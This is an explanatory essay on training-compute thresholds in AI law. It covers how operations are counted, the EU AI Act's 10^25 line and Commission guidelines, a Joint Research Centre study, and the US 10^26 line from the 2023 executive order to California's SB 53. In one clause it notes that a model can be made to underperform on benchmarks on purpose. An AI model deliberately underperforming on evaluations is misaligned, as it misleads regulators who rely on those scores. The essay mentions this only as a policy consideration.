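# Training-compute thresholds when AI becomes more efficient or never stops learning

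## What a training-compute threshold is and how the operations are counted

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set by law. A developer that uses more than that number to train an AI model has extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and guarding it against theft. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California sets it at 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

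Lawmakers worry about what a model can do. They count training operations because, over the past decade, the models that took the most operations to train were broadly also the most capable. Several practices are now weakening that link. Developers have found training methods that need fewer operations, they add capability when a model is being used, and they keep training models that people already rely on. Some also spread a training run over computers with many different owners. Whether a fixed count still identifies the most capable models depends first on which operations it includes, and then on how far each of these practices has gone.

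### What training is

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. During training, a computer compares these predictions with the actual tokens and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

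Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta published figures that most developers keep private. The model has 405 billion weights. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token across 15.6 trillion tokens, about half of them general knowledge and the rest mathematics, reasoning, code and text in many languages. In post-training, the team tuned the model over several rounds on sample answers and human preferences, and taught it skills such as using software tools. The weights then stay fixed, including during inference, when the finished model is run to answer someone's question. Inference also uses operations.

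Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice because no chip runs at full speed for a week.

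### Counting from the model

One way to count needs only the size of the model and the amount of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the 6 comes from in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, so a prediction takes about two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights means going through the same calculation in reverse, which takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per weight for each token.

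For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta reports. That is nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American one. The formula also works for older models. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

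The formula is still an approximation, because it leaves out the extra computation that attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the others, takes as passages get longer. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5 per cent used passages of 131,000. When Erben and colleagues allowed for such details, they got 4.06 × 10^25 operations, a difference of about 6 per cent. They recommend the simple formula unless its result differs greatly from an estimate based on the hardware.

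The word "active" matters far more, because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which the weights sit in separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. The other blocks perform no operations for that token, so they aren't counted. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights, 13 billion of them active per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the result is 1.3 × 10^24 operations, far below the European line. Using all 400 billion weights would give about 4 × 10^25, far above it. The lower number is correct because it counts the operations the computers actually performed. As a result, two models of the same overall size can differ thirtyfold in the count.

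### Counting from the machines

The other method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes both methods in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* and puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

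Llama's inputs are again public. The model card text on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page gives 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model, which is chips and time already multiplied together. The chips were H100s, and NVIDIA states their peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used. The Llama Team reports 41 per cent utilisation with 16,384 chips on passages of ordinary length. So:

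- 30.84 million hours × 3,600 = 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- at full speed, 1.10 × 10^26 operations
- at 41 per cent, 4.5 × 10^25 operations

That is about 19 per cent above the figure from the parameter formula. The operations used for attention account for part of the gap. The rest may come from work that the chip-hours include but the formula omits, such as post-training, or from hours lost to hardware faults. This is a guess, because the published figure is a single total.

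A gap of 19 per cent is smaller than usual. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A difference of that size hardly matters for a model at 4 × 10^25, but it can determine whether a model near the 10^25 threshold falls above or below it. A developer might get 8 × 10^24 from its parameter count and 1.1 × 10^25 from its chip logs, and would obviously prefer to report the lower figure. Erben and colleagues would require both numbers and take their geometric mean, which at the average gap is within a factor of about 1.18 of each estimate. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines and, according to the trade outlet PPC Land, accepts either within a 30 per cent margin of error.

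The methods also have different weaknesses. Chip logs cover everything run on the logged chips, including work the law doesn't count, but miss anything run on someone else's. Calculating operations from them also requires knowing the number format, since an H100's peak speed doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers. The parameter formula can separate one training stage from another, but outsiders can't check the result without the model's design and the size of its dataset, which developers guard closely. Erben and colleagues favor the hardware method for regulators, provided the law does not require a separate count for each technique.

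### Why lawmakers chose this measure

Much of Heim and Koessler's case for compute is practical. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, because using thousands of chips for months requires a plan. Erben and colleagues think a developer would normally know that a model will exceed the threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins. Developers can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can also check the count. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or design.

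Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold can leave universities and small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about 7 million dollars and one of 10^26 about 70 million, assuming a rental price of 1.80 dollars per H100-hour, which they call rather optimistic. These totals look low, because at the same price Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama would cost about 55 million dollars, roughly twice what their estimates imply for a run of that size. Either way, such runs are too expensive for universities and small firms.

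A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to ability. The evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which are patterns researchers find when they train a series of ever larger models and measure the loss, or error in predicting text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and the curve tends to continue well beyond the runs used to fit it. The Llama Team used this method to plan its model. It trained small models on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations, fitted the curve and extended it to 3.8 × 10^25, more than 3,000 times the largest of those budgets. It arrived at 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it then built. With some help from older Llama 2 models, the team used the same approach to forecast the finished model's score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of reasoning questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

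Loss is an error rate, but regulators want to know about a model's skills, which can improve suddenly as training compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark until about 2 × 10^22 operations, when the score rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. They may well be right, but for many tasks a nearly right answer is useless, so the jump in fully correct answers is what matters.

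### A first filter

Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each of these correlations is loose. Risk in particular depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which an operation count doesn't measure. They accept that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Hooker, a critic they reply to, had questioned whether compute is a proxy for risk at all and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete.

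They want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that selects, from a very large number of models, the few that deserve capability tests and a risk assessment. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. On this view, whether a model is above or below 10^25 operations does not show whether it would pass those tests. A cruder measure should trigger duties that are cheaper and easier to reverse. Compute alone can trigger notification and testing, as well as a few precautions such as securing the weights, provided the developer may drop those precautions if they prove unnecessary. Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it orders a full ecological risk assessment.

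The argument is convincing for harmless models that the filter catches by mistake, because their developers just have to do some paperwork and testing. It is less convincing for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because they never get a closer look unless the law provides another way to reach them. So when a threshold is used as a filter, missing a dangerous model is a much more serious error than including a harmless one.

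Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total, and downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Capability tests are supposed to detect those improvements, but only models above the threshold are tested. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, proposed counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updates of the final weights. By then they had the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model for which post-training made up about a fifth of the training compute.

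### When the same operations buy more

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a training method yields for a given amount of compute. It rises as researchers find better data, designs and procedures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes one estimate that the gains for language models are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Effective compute, which accounts for such gains, is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date.

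Suppose new methods reach a given capability with a quarter of the operations that the old ones needed. One developer trains a model with the old methods, using 2 × 10^25 operations, and another trains a model with the new methods, using 8 × 10^24. The first model's effective compute is 2 × 10^25 and the second's is 4 × 8 × 10^24, or 3.2 × 10^25. The second model should be more capable, but a threshold of 10^25 operations covers only the first.

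A threshold set in effective compute would put the two in the right order. But the factor of four isn't recorded in any chip log and has to be estimated by comparing models. Heim and Koessler therefore list effective compute among the measures that track risk better but are much harder to obtain. The example is less worrying than it may seem, because better methods spread, and Erben and colleagues note that developers have tended to use the savings for larger training runs. If the leading developers all do so, the largest runs of any given year will still produce that year's strongest models, even as a fixed threshold corresponds to more and more capability.

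That defence, both formulas and the thresholds themselves all assume that a model's capability is made in one large, finite training run. The formulas need a final number of training tokens and a final number of hours, so training has to end, and it has to end before release for the result to be useful. Someone also has to be able to count all the chips. Neither formula counts operations performed when the model is used, which assumes that they add little to what it can do. Heim and Koessler accepted in 2024 that pre-training might become less important, but expected any such shift to be gradual. By 2025, Erben and colleagues were describing the boundary between training and deployment as "rapidly dissolving".

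## The European Union's 10^25 line

Article 51 of the AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose AI models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them unless its provider shows otherwise. The European Commission can also impose these duties on a model below 10^25. A model under these duties is legally called a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, or systemic-risk model for short. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even from outside the EU.

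The European Commission published its official reading of these articles in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the law, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### A lower line at 10^23

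Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, so a provider must first determine whether its model is one. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, which are hard to check. The European Commission therefore uses a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even below 10^23.

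The Commission chose 10^23 operations as typical for training a model with a billion weights. Its consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the small models behind the draft were academic or non-profit research projects, which the Act isn't aimed at. Its remaining examples show that size and compute are only loosely related. One model with 3.8 billion weights took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below the 10^23 threshold. Another with only 600 million weights took 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

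Providers of general-purpose models must document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties start with Article 51.

### From an estimate to a classification

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it was made. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold.

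In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or, for a model it hasn't trained yet, forecasts of them. Good safeguards don't help the argument, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

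Rebuttal matters because the Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that rises as models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. A model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train might have been among the strongest in the world in 2023 and be well behind the leaders a few years later, but it is above the threshold at both times. By then its provider has a good argument for exemption, but providers have to make that argument separately for each model.

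A model below 10^25 has systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates it. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, provided that the model is as capable as the leading ones or has a comparable impact. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* lists the number of parameters, dataset size, training compute and the kinds of input and output among the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Benchmark results and market reach also count. The duties start when the provider is told of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest.

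This route is much weaker than the presumption. A provider above 10^25 has to notify the Commission, usually before training. For a smaller model, the Commission or its panel has to notice the model, gather evidence and make a case, probably after people have started using it.

The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. Providers of open-weight models are not exempt from these duties. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

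Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has signalled a gentle start, with an official promising a "constructive dialogue" with providers in an interview for Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

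### What goes into the total

Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation but does not define the term. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

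The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to update the weights or to generate synthetic data that isn't public. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Compute used to test the finished model, or to run experiments that only inform the researchers, doesn't count.

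Another exception covers distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The operations that went into training the teacher don't count towards the student's total. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of text and then trains a model with 20 billion weights on them:

- writing the text, at two operations per weight per token, takes 8.1 × 10^23
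- training the student, at six operations per weight per token, takes 1.2 × 10^23
- the student's total is 9.3 × 10^23

The count excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta used to train the teacher, about forty times that total. If the developer puts the trillion tokens online, the compute used to generate them seems to be excluded too, leaving 1.2 × 10^23 for the same student. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That is reasonable for text collected from the web, but much less so for a dataset the developer made itself.

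The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and it treats anything the provider later builds on that run, before or after release, as the same model. A company therefore can't restart the compute count by renaming a fine-tuned version. It is less clear how this fits with the phrase "prior to deployment" when training continues after release.

### When another company modifies the model

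A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. The European Commission made the threshold relative to the original compute because the same modification, such as training on a fixed amount of new text, takes more operations on a larger model. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission says that few modifications exceed the threshold today.

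For the largest models, a third of the original training compute can exceed the 10^25 threshold for an entire model. A third of Llama's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify Llama without becoming a provider.

Much smaller modifications can also change a model considerably. Post-training DeepSeek-R1 took a quarter as much compute as the training before it, and Erben and colleagues describe the improvement in reasoning as disproportionately large. If a different company had done that post-training on DeepSeek's model, the compute used would have stayed under the one-third mark.

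There is also a gap just below 10^25. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to another company's model that took 8 × 10^24, the modified model is above the threshold at 1.05 × 10^25, because the original operations count towards its total. But the company has added only 31 per cent, so by the one-third rule of thumb it isn't a provider and doesn't have to notify the Commission. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The Commission could still intervene if it found out that the model exists, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk changed significantly.

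### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues, writing for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, also start from whatever updates the final weights, but they draw the boundary differently. In doubtful cases, they count computation that either directly updates the weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They include computation by default because no regulator can list future training methods in advance.

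AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go by playing against itself, shows why counting only weight updates isn't enough. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and its neural network then learned from the result. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and the training on that move took 10^11, so counting only the updates would miss 99.8 per cent of the computation. They include the search in their count because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the network that was playing at the time.

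Erben and colleagues would require two estimates of the total, but would let providers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of it, unless the regulator asks for them. They based that figure on measurement error, rounding up the average gap of about 18 per cent between the geometric mean and each estimate.

A 20 per cent margin of error is sensible for thresholds that differ by factors of ten, but it is a poor guide to what matters for capability. The study includes a counterexample, Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by giving Llama 3.1 405B further post-training. One step, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training, and raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call the gain marginal, but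 warn that techniques using this little compute can greatly improve particular skills that matter for risk. Their safeguard is the regulator's right to ask, which works only if the regulator knows about the technique.

On individual techniques, their rulings and the Commission's compare as follows.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search during self-play | Counts, under the general rule | Counts |
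| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Doesn't count if other models could also train on it |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Running the teacher | Counts if it generates non-public data | Counts if it labels data as part of the student's training |
| Merging trained models into one | All training behind the combined weights counts | A shared base counts once, plus each model's own further training |
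| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | All training behind the combined weights counts | Only the largest component counts |
| Running several models side by side (an ensemble) | No specific rule | Their totals stay separate |
| Discarded training runs | Don't count if they yield only lessons for researchers | Don't count |

The sharpest disagreement is over synthetic data. Recital 111 lists its generation among the things to count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but would exclude it, arguing that a dataset can serve many models and that auditors can't reliably tell from a text which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, came from 17 models, many of which have undisclosed compute figures. The Commission's rule is closer to the recital but doesn't solve this problem. A developer that buys text from a closed model usually doesn't know how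 many active parameters that model has, so it can't calculate how much compute was used to generate the text.

The rule for assembled models is the riskier part of the study. If a developer combined ten models, each trained separately with 9 × 10^24 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which leaves the result below the threshold. Under the Commission's wording, the total is 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. Erben and colleagues reason that combining models mostly draws on skills the parts already have. They admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, though they saw no evidence that anyone does. The Commission's rule still looks safer, because a provider can rebut an overcount, while the regulator may never notice an undercounted model.

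Erben and colleagues' treatment of very low-precision training is hard to defend because it assumes that using less energy means performing proportionally fewer operations. BitNet, a model design with one-bit weights, uses about 38 times less energy for its arithmetic than standard designs. From this, they derive a factor of 0.16 to replace the 6 in the parameter formula, which would reduce the count for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations to 10^24. The Commission avoids the problem by counting every operation equally, whatever the number format.

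### Whether to raise it

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover the strongest models as they appear, aiming for the top 10 to 20, which means it has to rise with the largest training runs. A threshold meant to catch every model above a given level of ability would instead have to fall as training methods improve, and would soon cover more models than a regulator can test. They argue that 10^25 includes too many models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. The Act's wording supports their approach, since "most advanced" is a relative standard.

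They also report that training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold of 10^26 would also need revising fairly soon. In the detailed chapter on the threshold, they go beyond twice-yearly reviews and lean towards a permanent expert body, partly because developers could time their training runs around fixed review dates.

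Two developments could defeat this plan. If methods become more efficient faster than training runs grow, the strongest models will need less compute, and a threshold low enough to cover them will also cover many old ones. The greater danger is that developers keep reusing the same pre-trained models and improve them with post-training that uses little compute, so that capability rises while total training compute hardly changes. Erben and colleagues accept that this would invalidate compute-based governance entirely, but say that they see no sign of it, because training compute kept growing between 2018 and 2024. That growth shows that training runs were still getting larger, but not how much of the improvement in models came from post-training, and their own example of DeepSeek-R1 suggests a shift towards post-training.

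They rely on designation to cover strong models that need little compute, and they give the same answer to Hooker's objection that smaller models often outperform larger ones. They exclude computation at the time of use because, they argue, downstream companies decide how much of it to buy. That isn't true when a developer builds the model into its own product.

They considered two substitutes for a compute threshold and found neither clearly better. A threshold in dollars would measure nearly the same thing, but regulators would have to adjust it as computation gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and decide whether salaries and failed experiments count. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they exist only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose.

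### What the Commission has done since

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on an update, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. An internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). There is no sign of a change since, so 10^25 appears to have been the threshold in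 force when fines became possible in August.

The same note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as a low priority. But that work would become more important if the threshold rises, because models between 10^25 and 10^26 would then fall under the stricter duties mainly through designation, which depends on such criteria.

The guidelines also seem unchanged. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives their publication date as 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives it as 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake, since that is exactly a year later and a Saturday. Lawmakers did amend the AI Act itself in 2026. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), since updated, links those amendments to missing technical standards and delays in setting up national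 authorities. The amendments mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a separate category from general-purpose models.

A reliable count of the models now above 10^25 is hard to find. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Forecasts by Erben and colleagues for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. Developers must report their models' training compute to the Commission but rarely publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it and decide what to include. For a distilled model like the one above, that decision alone can change the total almost eightfold.

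## The American 10^26 line, from the 2023 executive order to California's SB 53

The American threshold is ten times the European one, and it began as a stopgap. In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines these models mostly by their abilities. They have at least tens of billions of weights, work across a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons.

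A company can't check most of that definition before it has trained the model. Biden left the Secretary to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their reports had to cover training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would need about 174 days to perform 10^26 operations at the same utilisation.

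Companies also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. The rule would not have covered two linked data centres with half that capacity each. President Trump revoked the whole order when he took office in January 2025.

### A lower line for biology

For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, the reporting line was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the 10^26 line. Sequence data are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. The chips used to train Llama would perform 10^23 operations in about four hours.

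Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identifies one protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, at about six times the 10^23 line. It has 100 billion weights and its developers trained it on a trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives 6 × 10^23. That is only about twice GPT-3's total, and GPT-3 is no longer considered advanced. Yet xTrimoPGLM-100B beat smaller protein models on most benchmark tasks and showed promise in designing new proteins. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the line, and compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year.

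The lower threshold implies that the number of operations needed for a dangerous skill depends on the training data. A model trained only on proteins can become good at proteins with far less compute than a general model of the same size needs to become good at anything worrying. That supports a separate threshold for biology, though the order's reporting provisions contain no derivation of either 10^23 or 10^26.

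The word "primarily" left a gap for models trained on some biological data but mostly on text. Galactica-120B, a language model, used more than 10^23 operations and was trained on protein and gene databases as well as text. Because text made up most of its data, Epoch AI concluded that it probably didn't have to be reported. The training data for a general model using 10^25 operations could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still consist mostly of text. The model might then match or beat the specialised models that companies did have to report. A rule based on the amount of biological data, rather than its share, would have covered such a model.

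### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, describes the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The bill covered a model only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars at average cloud prices.

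The 100 million dollar cost test could have changed which models were covered. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of 70 million dollars for 10^26 operations, a model just above the compute line would have been exempt. Scaling up from Meta's chip-hours at the same rental price gives about 145 million, so the same model would have been covered. A developer that used its chips less efficiently was therefore more likely to be regulated. As computation got cheaper, models would also have needed more operations to reach 100 million dollars.

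Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model, while fine-tuning with less legally produced a derivative of the original. The threshold is close to a third of 10^26, but it was fixed, whereas the European one-third rule depends on the original model's compute. The bill used the term "post-training modifications" for capability added by other means, such as giving a model tools or combining it with other software. These modifications also produced only a derivative, however much they improved the model. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the final bill also covered outsiders who spent 10 million dollars or more on modifying a model.

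From 2027, a new state body was to reset both compute figures every year by regulation, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) makes two objections to judging models by size and cost. The first is that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so regulating only the largest could give the public false confidence. The second is that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of large models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

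The history of the biological line supports his point about specialised models. His complaint about use is fair for harms such as biased hiring, which arise from particular uses. It is weaker for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, such as those from mass-casualty weapons, because a general model may help someone cause them whatever its developer released it for.

Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and exactly a year after the veto he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which kept the compute line at 10^26 but changed the duties. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to put safeguards in place and be able to shut it down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. This change fits the argument that a crude measure should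 trigger only light duties, but it does not help identify the small, dangerous models that Newsom had warned about.

### The wording of SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on a broad dataset, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on proteins has none of these features, so the law doesn't cover it at any size. The bill also omits the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biology.

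California's law counts both integer and floating-point operations, and an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, with a set of digits and an exponent. Chips can do some of a model's arithmetic with integers, so a law that counted only floating-point operations would give developers a reason to switch to integers.

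SB 53 takes the phrase from the executive order but leaves out the order's definitions. Biden's order counted any mathematical operation "or assignment". Taken literally, that includes storing a number in memory, which neither of the usual formulas counts. SB 53 doesn't define an operation, prescribe a formula or set a margin of error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. A developer whose estimates from parameter count and from chip logs fall on opposite sides of the line has no official way to choose between them.

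The total must include the compute used in the first training run. It must also include what the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" of an earlier foundation model. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, has become a large part of post-training. The law doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. The list may not be complete, since it follows the words "shall include", but a developer could reasonably leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation.

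The duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the line. This definition is a problem when two companies train the same model. Suppose a company takes Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and adds 7 × 10^25 of its own. The result, at 1.08 × 10^26, is a frontier model. But each company used less than 10^26, so on the most natural reading the model has no frontier developer and nobody owes the duties. One could argue that whoever pushes the total over the line inherits the earlier operations, but the words "the person has used" make this harder to argue.

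Because the definition includes intention, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it plans to take past the line. At that point it has no model to release and so no report to publish, but whistleblower protection already applies. The company may not retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. This part of the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models in general, so the protection also covers dangers from the company's smaller models. The rest of the law imposes almost no duties for models below 10^26.

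### Training after release

The European recital refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", but SB 53 has no such end point. Suppose a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^25 operations and continues reinforcement learning at 5 × 10^24 a month. Under SB 53, the model's count passes 10^26 during the third month. Taken literally, the European phrase would keep the count at 9 × 10^25, although the Commission's guidelines also cover a model after release.

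California's wording is better suited to models that keep learning, but it is much less clear what the developer must do when a model crosses the line. A transparency report is due before or when "deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of one. A model that becomes a frontier model while customers are already using it fits neither description well. Large developers must publish their own method for deciding when a modification is substantial, so a company may count every operation correctly and still decide that no single month's training was big enough to need a new report.

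Operations spent answering users' questions don't count at all, because the threshold applies to the computing power used to train the model.

### The revenue test

A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than 500 million dollars in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a model when they release it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing such risks, summarise their risk assessments for each release, and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using their models internally.

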